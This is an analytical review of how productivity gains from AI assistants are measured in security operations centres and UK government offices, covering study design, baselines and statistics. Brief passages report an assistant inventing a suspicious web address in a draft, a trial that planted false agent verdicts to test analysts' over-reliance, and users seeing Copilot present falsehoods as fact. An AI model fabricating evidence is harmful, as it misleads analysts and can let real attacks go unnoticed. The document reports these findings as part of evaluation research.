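Asking the analysts before the launch was sensible because their opinion of the assistant could not yet affect how they remembered working without it, but those memories could still be inaccurate.

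Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, compared remembered and measured time for 33 students in a programming course. The researchers estimated how long each assignment took from the gaps between logged keystrokes. Across 105 assignments, students overestimated their time in 78% of cases and reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour worked. If A3 had overestimated by that much, the true time by hand would be about 10 minutes and the saving would fall from 49% to 27%. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* cites earlier work in which health professionals often overestimated their documentation time by as much as a factor of two. If A3 had overestimated by a factor of two, the saving would disappear.

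Homework spread over several days is a poor model for a 15-minute ticket, though, and the error may run the other way. Hart and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about 24,500 people tended to overestimate intervals shorter than 15 minutes and underestimate longer ones. By that pattern, A5's estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket is probably too high, and the 20 to 30 minutes for a complex one is probably too low. The lower baseline for routine tickets would make the assistant look even worse on them. Most of A2's and A3's estimates are close to 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't clearly show whether to raise or lower them.

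A small test by the same team gives A3's memory some support. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how the two fieldworkers timed eight real tickets, doing each one once by hand and once with an early version of the assistant. They alternated the order and reported an average time saving of about 40%. The order mattered a great deal, because whoever does a ticket a second time already knows the answer. The assistant cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but by only 4% on the four they did with the assistant first.

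A fairer comparison uses only the first attempt at each ticket. By hand, first attempts took 16 minutes on average, close to the 15 that A3 remembered. With the assistant they took 10, a saving of 37%. This is the team's only published measurement of manual work for this assistant, and it suggests a real gain. But it compares four tickets done by hand with four different tickets done with the assistant, and the two people who timed them had built the tool. Banstola and colleagues treat the test as evidence of feasibility rather than a conclusive result.

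Even if the analysts remembered their usual ticket times accurately, those times would be the wrong baseline, because the analysts chose which alerts to take to the assistant. At least 15 of the 108 tickets came from the same alert, which fires when a computer connects to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from outside. Such connections are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. An experienced analyst knows this and probably handles these tickets faster than average even without the assistant, so comparing them with a "usual" 15 minutes would exaggerate the time saved.

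Selection probably weakened over the months. Towards the end A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using their name for the assistant. If that was literally true, A2's last tickets were close to a full sample of A2's work, but A2 was no longer producing unassisted tickets to compare them with.

### Why reused drafts are not correct drafts

The study's other main result is that analysts kept most of what the assistant wrote. The researchers scored each draft by the words it shared with the final report, ignoring word order. The median score was 96.7%. A score of 50% means almost no reuse, because a report an analyst writes from scratch still mentions the same addresses and machine names.

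The reuse score gives very little weight to the part of the report that matters most. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action the assistant had recommended and filed the report with none, yet median reuse on those tickets was still 94.2%. A recommendation to isolate a computer takes up only a few words of a long report, so deleting it barely lowers the score even though it reverses what happens next.

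Reuse also rises when only a draft's appearance improves. Analysts could rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to suit their own habits. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where they had done so and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original instructions. The researchers interpreted this as growing trust that improved productivity. But the researchers' own revised instructions, which changed only the report's layout, had a median of 94.2% on 15 tickets. These figures come from different people and tickets, so the comparison is loose, but a better layout could account for much of the difference.

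Heavy reuse of AI drafts doesn't imply that anyone saved time, either. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who could answer a patient from an AI draft or from a blank page. When clinicians made real use of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of its words. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds, against 157 for replies from a blank page, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clinicians wrote faster with a draft but spent longer reading before they began. They chose when to use one, so this comparison also has a selection problem, but both times were measured. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings were also inconsistent in other trials of AI-drafted replies, even though many clinicians felt less burdened.

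The 67% agreement is not an accuracy rate either. Most of the disagreements were on tickets the assistant called uncertain. It gave 40 tickets that label, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, including the 15 tunnel alerts. The assistant lacked the local knowledge needed to settle such cases. The assistant and the analysts directly contradicted each other on only seven tickets, which the assistant called malicious and the analysts called benign. The researchers judged one of these a clear mistake by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample cited in the alert's background reading as if it were on the computer in question. They thought the other six could be read either way.

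Agreement between the analysts and the assistant is even less informative, because the analysts read the assistant's draft before deciding and could have adopted its mistakes. The figures imply that the assistant called 38 tickets benign and that analysts closed them all as benign. A missed attack would most likely be among those 38, but nobody independent rechecked them. The researchers say the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy and suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets.

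The researchers do offer one reassuring case, in which the assistant invented a suspicious web address and an analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. The invented address looked no different from a real one in the draft. Because the researchers compared the drafts with what the lookups had returned, they had a fair chance of finding other inventions, but much less chance of finding a wrong conclusion that an analyst and the assistant had both drawn from genuine evidence.

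### What a few weeks of timing would have settled

The researchers explain that controlled experiments were not feasible in a working security centre and that they wanted to disturb the analysts as little as possible. Timing the analysts' work without the AI would not have required an experiment. The researchers had been inside the centre for about ten months before the launch, and in the last few weeks of that period analysts could have loaded each ticket into the assistant's interface with the AI switched off. Tickets would then have been timed with the same clock, from the same starting point, as after the launch.

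Timing tickets handled without the assistant would have replaced the remembered times with measured ones. Interruptions would then have counted in both sets of times, instead of only against the assistant. The researchers could also have compared tunnel alerts handled with the assistant to those handled without it, which would have removed much of the distortion from analysts' choice of tickets. The number of tickets needed depends on how widely the times vary.

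The published evidence does not show whether the assistant made A5 faster or slower. A5's median time with the assistant was 20.6 minutes. If A5's median by hand, timed the same way on a similar mix of tickets, had been 30 minutes, the assistant would have saved 31% of that time. If it had been 15 minutes, the assistant would have made A5 37% slower.

A baseline from a few weeks in spring would not have accounted for changes in the alerts or the staff by July, so the analysts would also have needed to keep timing some unassisted tickets after the launch. Counting closed tickets per shift is a poor substitute for timing them. Simon Ou, who co-wrote the study, warns in the University of South Florida's *Anthropological perspective assists USF cybersecurity researcher in addressing SOC burnout* that such a count gives analysts a reason to pick the easiest tickets and leave the complicated and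 possibly more dangerous ones.

Timing would also have missed a benefit that A2 described: the assistant took over the boring procedural steps and left time to go into more depth on a ticket. An analyst who spends the saved minutes that way closes tickets no faster but may make fewer mistakes. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second analyst to recheck samples of tickets from before and after the launch, without knowing which were which.

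## Microsoft's security assistant measured against control groups

The University of South Florida researchers had no record of when an analyst started working on a ticket by hand, but Microsoft's security software, Defender XDR, records when an analyst first opens an incident and when someone marks it resolved. Microsoft researchers used those times to compare organisations that adopted the company's assistant, Security Copilot, with similar organisations that did not. They also ran randomised trials with known right answers, so they could count mistakes.

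Security Copilot is a language-model assistant that works inside Defender. It summarises incidents (bundles of related alerts), explains malicious scripts, suggests next steps and turns plain-language questions into searches of the security logs.

### Eighty-nine adopters and their matches

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied 180 days of Defender records, from 3 March to 30 August 2024. They counted an organisation as an adopter from the day it first used Copilot. They built a comparison group by propensity score matching. They predicted each organisation's probability of adopting Copilot from its industry, country, market segment and number of licences for each Microsoft security product, then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. The final data covered 89 adopters, 88 non-adopters (two adopters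 shared a match) and 95,522 incidents.

The researchers measured time to resolution from when an analyst first opened an incident to when it was marked resolved. They kept only incidents resolved within 12 hours, reasoning that shift changes and new priorities drive longer times. They also dropped adopters with fewer than 200 uses of Copilot, or with fewer than 15 incidents either before or after adoption. Before adoption, incidents took an average of 58 minutes to resolve at the adopters and 53 minutes at their matched controls.

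The comparison includes all of an adopter's eligible incidents, whether or not anyone used Copilot on them, so it avoids the selection bias of comparing assisted incidents with unassisted ones.

### From a logarithm to a percentage

Bono and colleagues used difference-in-differences on the logarithm of resolution time. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal differences, so this method assumes that, without Copilot, times in both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Using plain minutes would have meant assuming that they changed by the same number of minutes, which is implausible when teams start from different levels. If attacks become harder to investigate and a team that averaged 10 minutes now needs 12, a team that averaged 100 minutes will more likely need 120 than 102.

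Without its control variables, the regression is:

log(time) = α + η · adopter + γₜ · month t + βₜ · (adopter in month t)

η is the constant difference between adopters and their matches, γₜ is the change in both groups in month t after adoption, and βₜ is the additional change among adopters. The controls include the calendar week, the industry and country, the incident's severity, the number of alerts in it and the products that raised them.

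Suppose resolution times changed by a factor A at the adopters and by a factor B at their matches. Then β = log A − log B = log(A/B), so e^β = A/B. If that ratio is 0.70, adopters took 70% of the time they would have taken had their times changed by the same factor as their matches' times, a saving of 30%. The researchers therefore report the saving as 1 − e^β. In the third month β was about −0.36, which is a saving of about 30%. Reading β directly as a percentage would overstate the saving at 36%.

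The matched organisations went from 53 minutes before adoption to 52 in the third month. On the same path, adopters would have gone from 58 minutes to about 57, and a 30% saving would bring that down to about 40.

That conversion assumes Copilot shortens quick and slow incidents by the same proportion, which Bono and colleagues do not show. An average of logarithms gives short incidents as much influence as long ones. If the assistant halved a 10-minute incident and did nothing for a 90-minute one, the regression would estimate a saving of 29%, while the team's total time would fall from 100 minutes to 95.

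### Three estimates, one of them barely significant

| Months since adoption | Estimated saving in resolution time | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One | −3% (slower) | 0.82 |
| Two | 13% | 0.40 |
| Three or more | 30% | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if Copilot made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The third estimate's p-value is just below that threshold, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of less than 1% to one of about 51%. The researchers also tested three estimates. If Copilot made no difference, three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

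Bono and colleagues reran the analysis with other settings, such as a two-day limit instead of 12 hours or a higher minimum number of Copilot uses. Most versions gave savings of 29 to 34% with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one setting, but they are not independent confirmations because they largely reuse the same incidents. The result weakened more when the researchers included very short incidents, which the main analysis had excluded using a minimum length that the paper does not state. The saving fell to 23% and the p-value rose to 0.16.

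### What a growing gain rules out

A novelty effect would shrink over time, but these estimates grow from a slight loss to a 30% saving, so early enthusiasm is a poor explanation for the third month's saving. However, the researchers did not test whether the third month differs from the first, and the data cover too short a period to show a later decline like the one in open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, where gains faded after two months.

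Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn how to fit Copilot into their work. They also mention slow spread among analysts, which would produce the same curve without any learning. They count time from the organisation's first use of Copilot, when the only user may be a single curious analyst. Suppose Copilot saves 30% on every incident where analysts use it, from the first day. If they use it on a tenth of incidents in the first month, four tenths in the second and all of them in the third, the organisation's savings will be 3%, 12% and 30%. Individual analysts could be losing interest while the total rises, as in the eSentire example.

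Other changes at the adopters could also produce a growing gain. An organisation may buy Copilot because its security team has just received a larger budget, which also pays for more analysts, other software and training. New analysts take weeks to become useful, so times would fall gradually even if Copilot had no effect. Matching on industry and licences does not rule this out, because a bank that has just hired five analysts can look the same in the records as one that has not.

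All customers face the same price, so those that expect the largest benefit are the most likely to buy, and Bono and colleagues warn that their estimate would then overstate the gain for everyone else. Requiring at least 200 uses also excludes organisations that tried Copilot and gave up before then. Lowering the minimum to 100 left the estimate unchanged, but both versions exclude a customer that stopped after 20 uses.

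The mix of organisations also changes from month to month. Those that adopted in the last two months of the record have no third month of data, so the 30% comes only from earlier adopters. If earlier adopters were better prepared, the estimate would rise as later ones dropped out. Following the same organisations through all three months would have prevented this.

Microsoft's later study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025), estimates the gains at 18 to 30% across security and device management. It has the same weakness, since the researchers could not control for which organisations chose to adopt the assistant.

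### What time to resolution leaves out

Time to resolution starts when an analyst opens the incident, so it excludes time spent in the queue but includes any later interruptions. Teams also do not all measure the same span. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hype to ROI* that no single standard governs which metrics a security centre should use. In the framework they adopt, MTTR stands for mean time to respond and ends when the incident is handed over to the response team, whereas Microsoft uses it for mean time to resolution.

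The measure covers only closed incidents, and Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. If Copilot's summaries help analysts spot the easy incidents and take those first, the average will fall while the hard ones stay open. Controlling for severity and number of alerts reduces this problem, but an incident can be hard for reasons that neither captures.

Most seriously, an analyst who dismisses a real attack as a false alarm after two minutes improves the average time, and the 2024 study did not measure whether decisions were correct. *Generative AI in Live Operations* used reopened incidents as a stand-in for errors. This helps, but people reopen an incident only when they notice the mistake, so an attack that everyone missed would still count as a success.

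### Novices, professionals and a slow response task

Randomised trials can measure accuracy directly. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports on trials of 149 security novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals over the following winter. Half of each group, chosen at random, used Defender with Copilot, and the other half used Defender alone. Everyone investigated the same two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one with a hijacked email account. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

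| Task | Novices: accuracy | Novices: time | Professionals: accuracy | Professionals: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 34% higher | 22% faster | 12% higher | 10% faster* |
| Incident report | 25% higher | 17% faster | 1% lower* | 21% faster |
| Response | 43% higher | 19% faster* | 1% higher* | 26% slower |
| Written summary | 80% more key facts | 29% faster* | 49% more key facts | 46% faster |
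| Overall | 35% higher | 26% faster | 7% higher | 23% faster |

*Not significant at the 5% level. The overall accuracy figures cover the three multiple-choice tasks.*

Copilot made the novices much more accurate. The professionals mainly became faster, except on the response task, where they took longer and scored no better. Edelman and colleagues blame the 20 seconds or more that Copilot often took to open. That is plausible because unaided professionals finished this task far sooner than any other task. A 20-second wait adds 3% to a ten-minute task and a third to a one-minute task. Later versions may load faster, but an expert who already knows the answer will still gain little from reading a suggestion.

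The time figures rely on an estimate of how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. The researchers made this adjustment because many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed, which is quick. They based the estimate on the relation between time and score within the control group. This assumes that extra time would have raised a person's score by as much as slower people in the group outscored faster ones. But some people score well because they know more, and extra time would not have closed that gap for the others. The novices' 26% therefore depends on an assumption that the trial did not test.

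Novices with Copilot finished only 5 minutes sooner than those without it, but thought it had saved them 38 minutes. Edelman and colleagues suggest that people may have been imagining how long work of the same quality would have taken without Copilot, but acknowledge that users sharply overestimated the saving, which fits with their enjoying the tool.

The gains in the written summaries need the most caution. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and a language model counted how many of 15 key facts each text contained. The researchers did not instruct the model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with six key facts and two invented ones would have scored the same as one with only the six.

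The professionals also worked without any of their usual tools. This isolated Copilot's effect, but the baseline was unrealistic because they would normally have had something better than Defender alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), a related Microsoft trial with freelancers, let both groups use web searches and other AI tools. It therefore estimated what Copilot adds to the tools people already have, which is closer to the decision a buyer faces now. Bono and colleagues report that its Copilot users were 35% more accurate and took 31% less time.

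### Counting mistakes when the answer is known

A researcher who knows the right answers can calculate an error rate directly, but in security work that rate can hide the most serious mistakes. Suppose 25 emails include 5 malicious ones. One analyst flags 8 emails, 4 of them malicious, and so makes 5 mistakes (4 false alarms and 1 missed attack). Another calls all 25 harmless and also makes 5 mistakes. Both have an error rate of 20%, but the second analyst missed every attack.

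Researchers therefore use two further scores. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious (4 of 8 for the first analyst, or 50%). Recall is the share of malicious emails that the analyst flagged (4 of 5, or 80%). The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.62.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, used these scores to test a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal information or money). Expert graders and security researchers examined 93 real emails in depth and judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so to test whether analysts would catch errors, Bono reversed its verdict on certain emails and attached a believable false explanation to each. Each of the 167 professional analysts then judged 25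 emails, including one real attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

The analysts were randomly assigned to three groups. A control group got the emails in random order. An "Aware" group got the emails the agent had flagged first, saw its verdicts and explanations, and learned roughly how often the agent was right. A "Blind" group got the emails in the same order as the Aware group but wasn't told about any AI, so that Bono could separate the value of the sorting from that of the verdicts. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified attack earned four times as many points as a correctly cleared email.

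The Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group and 24% less on harmless ones, although the second difference could be chance. The two groups' total times were about the same. Bono interprets this as analysts focusing their attention where it was needed. The order of the queue may also have contributed, because people often take more care at the start of a task. The Blind group's times would help test this, but Bono compares the Aware group's times only with the control group's.

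| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Control | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | Agreed | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, but wrong (planted) | Made the same mistake | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, and right | Agreed | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, but wrong (planted) | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |

*The control group did not see the verdicts. Its figures show how often it reached the same answer unaided.*

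The differences in the first two rows could be chance, so Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's warnings without checking them. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as analysts who saw none. The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* named over-reliance as their central concern, and this result measures it directly. Tiredness may account for part of the gap, since the Aware group always saw these emails after the first five.

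The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a projection rather than a rate measured in the trial. Bono calculated what the Aware group would have achieved if, as in Microsoft's product, the agent closed the emails it considered harmless and analysts saw only the rest. The emails that analysts would never have opened account for 83% of the gain. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples, and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, the multiple drops to 3.1.

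Bono recommends the rule because analysts mostly agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts. But the Aware group still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. In 1,000 reported emails with the trial's 12% share of attacks, an agent with 80% recall would miss about 24. Analysts who checked its work might catch 13 of those, but they would have to read roughly 880 more emails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful phishing email would do to the organisation.

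The trial cannot rule out a loss of protection either. Under the 80% assumption, recall was 70% in the Aware group and 79% in the control group. After adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points and could be due to chance, but each analyst saw so few attacks that the trial could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

### Why live work rarely has an answer key

Incidents in a working security centre arrive without labels, and often nobody can label them later. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, for example, most outright contradictions between the assistant and an analyst stayed unresolved.

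Missed attacks are even harder to count because real ones are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a reviewer who rechecked 10,000 randomly chosen alerts would expect to find about one real attack. A team can instead plant known test attacks or have experts recheck the kinds of alert where a miss is most likely. Either method gives an error rate only for the cases chosen, not for the whole queue.

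### How much the vendor's role matters

Microsoft employees ran these studies on a Microsoft product, and participants in the Copilot trials knew whether they had the assistant. People with an impressive new tool may try harder, and those without one may give up sooner. Random assignment does not prevent this. It also does not remove a novelty effect, because participants were tested in a single sitting while the tool was new to them. The live-operations study follows use for longer but lacks random assignment, so neither design fully makes up for the other's weakness.

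The vendor also chose the tasks. Edelman and colleagues concede that theirs were closely linked to Copilot's capabilities and that real work would not match those capabilities as well. However, Microsoft's researchers made their other findings more credible by publishing unfavourable results, including the slower experts, the novices' inflated estimates and the attacks that analysts missed after a wrong verdict.

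The company's marketing is less careful. In a blog post, Microsoft (2026) described the phishing results as coming from "independent" randomised studies, although the paper's only author works for the company. It also wrote that analysts "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails", leaving out "per minute". Unaided analysts caught 79% of the malicious emails, so finding 6.5 times as many was impossible. In *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, Microsoft writes that live-operations studies and trials show its agents bringing "immediate, integrated value", but the 2024 live study of Copilot found no significant gain in the first two months.

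Independent checks are few and small. For a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis*, Yusifbayli (2025) had nine analysts investigate simulated attacks with and without Security Copilot. The 42 investigations by hand took 1,140 minutes in total, and the 42 with Copilot took 469, or 59% less. Yusifbayli rotated the incidents among analysts but apparently didn't vary which round came first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Although the incidents had known answers, the thesis compares only time and confidence, and its evidence on accuracy is the analysts' own opinion that Copilot helped. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested another company's tool, Dropzone AI, on simulated alerts and reported that investigations were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate.

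Work from 2026 has mostly reassessed the earlier evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes the Copilot trial as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. Its table also mistakenly attributes the professionals' 7% accuracy gain and 46% saving on summaries to the novices.

Casoria and colleagues regard the evidence from live operations as promising but confounded. They simulated the finances of a security centre that adopts a language model, counting the time analysts spend checking its output and redoing work it got wrong. Most configurations they modelled lost money. The profitable ones combined low capital costs with a model accurate enough for analysts to trust its output without redoing the work, which faster closures cannot establish.

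## Office assistants in the UK government: minutes reported and output observed

Security software logs when someone opens and closes an incident, but no similar log exists for a civil servant writing a briefing, so evaluators of office assistants tend to ask staff how much time they saved. Several UK government teams did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 and 2025. One also timed a few people at work, and Microsoft researchers had already studied the same product using a lottery and software logs. The results differ widely, partly because the teams measured different things.

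### How one survey question produced 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations who had Copilot from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Its headline result is that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year.

That figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff estimated their average daily saving by picking a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". The analysts replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the answers.

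Counting everyone above an hour as exactly 60 minutes is cautious, but the scale can also overstate savings because it had no option for losing time. Someone who spent 20 minutes a day correcting bad drafts could only pick the lowest range, which has a midpoint of 2.5 minutes saved. If half of a team gained 20 minutes a day and the other half lost 20, the true average would be zero, but this method would give about 11 minutes saved.

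The survey also drew 7,115 responses from 20,000 licence holders, and the respondents were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical 30-day period. If everyone who did not respond had saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That is too low, since many of them did use Copilot, but 26 minutes is probably too high.

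The Government Digital Service says it could not identify how staff spent the time they saved. It found that 82% of respondents would not want to go back to working without Copilot, and Microsoft reports that nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences after the trial. Staff and managers evidently valued the assistant, but they might have valued it just as much if it only made dull work more pleasant.

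### Work that exists only because the tool does

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran its own, more thorough evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences. Volunteers received about 70% of them, and the department gave the rest to randomly chosen staff so that the pilot would include people who had not asked for the tool.

Licence holders kept a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task on which they used Copilot, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of them, so roughly 35% of the volunteers took part but only 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The department did not adjust for this difference because the two groups were similarly satisfied. But the people most likely to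 be missing are those who received a licence they hadn't asked for and ignored both the tool and the diary.

The diary's best feature was that it included questions on whether the person had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a Copilot licence. The department called a task novel if someone did it only because they had Copilot. It counted all the time spent on novel tasks as a loss, because nobody saves time on a task they would not otherwise have done. It did the same for tasks where the person discarded the output.

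Suppose someone spends half an hour making an illustration with Copilot and guesses that it would have taken two and a half hours by hand. The simple calculation gives a saving of two hours. If the person would never have made the illustration without Copilot, the department's method gives a loss of half an hour.

| Task | Cases | Hours saved, as reported | Counting unused output as a loss | Also counting novel tasks as a loss |
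|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 81 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing written material | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slides and presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
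| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The reported saving for drafting hardly changes, presumably because civil servants have to write their briefings anyway. Brainstorming loses three quarters of its reported saving. Across the 15 kinds of task for which the department published this breakdown, the average saving, weighted by number of cases, falls from about 63 minutes per task to 53 after the first adjustment and 27 after the second. Novel tasks account for 40% of the time that staff thought they had saved.

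No other study of Copilot discussed here traces novelty and convenience use so directly. Some novel tasks are worth doing, though. One user with a hearing disability could relax in meetings because Copilot would supply anything they missed. If nobody would otherwise have taken notes, such a transcript counts as a loss of time despite its real benefit. The adjusted figures are therefore a strict estimate of time saved and exclude the value of new work. The diary also asked how important each task was and why the person chose Copilot for it. Comparing those answers for novel and ordinary tasks would help separate useful new work from play.

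Across the 300 diaries, the adjusted savings average about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day. This is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, but partly by coincidence, because that figure includes no deduction for novel tasks. Without the adjustments, the diary average would be about 56 minutes a day.

Even the lower figure looks high for the average licence holder when compared with usage data. The department's dashboard recorded 72 Copilot actions per person over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save 21 minutes for the daily saving to reach 24 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but rewording an email would not. The people who kept diaries probably used Copilot more than other licence holders, but the department could not check because the dashboard did not break usage down by person.

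### Eleven people and a stopwatch

The department knew that enthusiasts might exaggerate, so it also watched 11 people do short, invented tasks. Six had Copilot and five did not. An analyst who did not know who had Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy and quality.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
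| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

*Times are in minutes and seconds.*

Copilot users were much faster and better at summarising reports. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis. They made slides in a little over half the time, but the slides were poor. The slides presented the results of the data analysis, so mistakes in the analysis may have carried over.

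Each figure is an average of two or three people, so one unusually skilled or slow participant could have produced any of these gaps. The department rightly treats the sessions as supplementary, but it still relies on them to conclude that self-report bias had only a small effect, citing similar trends in the sessions and the diaries. Yet it also reports that the two conflict on data analysis and slides. Diary-keepers reported saving time on data analysis and were satisfied with at least 74% of those cases, whereas observed participants took longer and scored lower.

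Of diary respondents, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied and 19% did not answer. Users were satisfied with slides in only 54% of cases, so they noticed some of the weak results. They were less likely to notice an analysis that was wrong but looked finished. Of all respondents, 22% remembered Copilot presenting something false as fact, 43% had seen no such case and 11% were unsure.

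### A comparison group, but no starting point

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not. Both groups answered survey questions about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for grade, age, job and interest in AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day.

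The 19 minutes are the average of the department's estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. If these were all daily savings, they would add up to 155 minutes, but when the department asked users directly about their total saving, only 30% said it was more than an hour a day. The 19 minutes are better understood as the typical gap between users and non-users on one kind of task, and should not be compared with the other trial's 26 minutes.

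The size of that gap depends heavily on the department's adjustment for interest in AI. The estimate was 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 9 to 14) before the adjustment and 19 minutes (17 to 22) after it. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks when they do not have Copilot, so a simple comparison hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but the survey asked users about their initial interest only after they had worked with Copilot for months, and those who came to like it may remember having been keener than they were. A short survey before the licences went out would have avoided this and given the department a baseline for the tasks.

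The department acknowledges that it had no baseline, did not allocate licences at random and relied on self-reports for every outcome. These limits apply equally to its findings that Copilot improved job satisfaction and the quality of work, since staff rated their own satisfaction and work.

### What the software recorded

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a randomised study of Copilot at 66 large firms, avoids most of these problems. A lottery decided which of 7,137 workers got the assistant, and the researchers took their results from software logs rather than self-reports. They followed the workers for up to six months between September 2023 and October 2024.

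The logs counted an email session as starting when someone opened a message and ending once they had stopped reading for 15 minutes. Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the study, and access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. The researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because of the lottery. Neither group answered fewer email conversations than before, so workers did not save time by ignoring colleagues.

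The saving in email time appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the study, although the share of workers using Copilot in a given week fell from its early peak to about 37%. This is good evidence against a novelty effect on this saving. It also suggests that much of the abandoned use had not been saving time on email, like the curiosity use in the example of the 100 tickets.

Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, but their time in meetings did not change. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report, suggests that better meetings may lead people to move more work into them, such as brainstorming, as often as to shorten them. The report also notes that shortening a meeting requires everyone to agree, whereas one person can change how they handle an inbox. An evaluator who looked for the benefit where people used Copilot most would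 therefore have looked in the wrong program.

Email is the one task that nearly every team measured, and the estimates vary greatly.

| Source | Yardstick | Saving on email |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | Users' own estimates, adjusted | About 12 minutes per email task |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | Stopwatch, five people | 13 seconds on one email |
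| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey answers of users and non-users | 25 minutes a day |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Software logs, random assignment | About 15 minutes a day |

The last figure includes reading as well as writing, and most of the gain may come from reading, since Copilot can summarise long exchanges. The observed email was a short new message, which left little time to save. The logs are still the best of these measurements, but they would miss the time a worker spent reading if they asked Copilot for a summary in another program instead of opening the messages.

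### Where the saved minutes go

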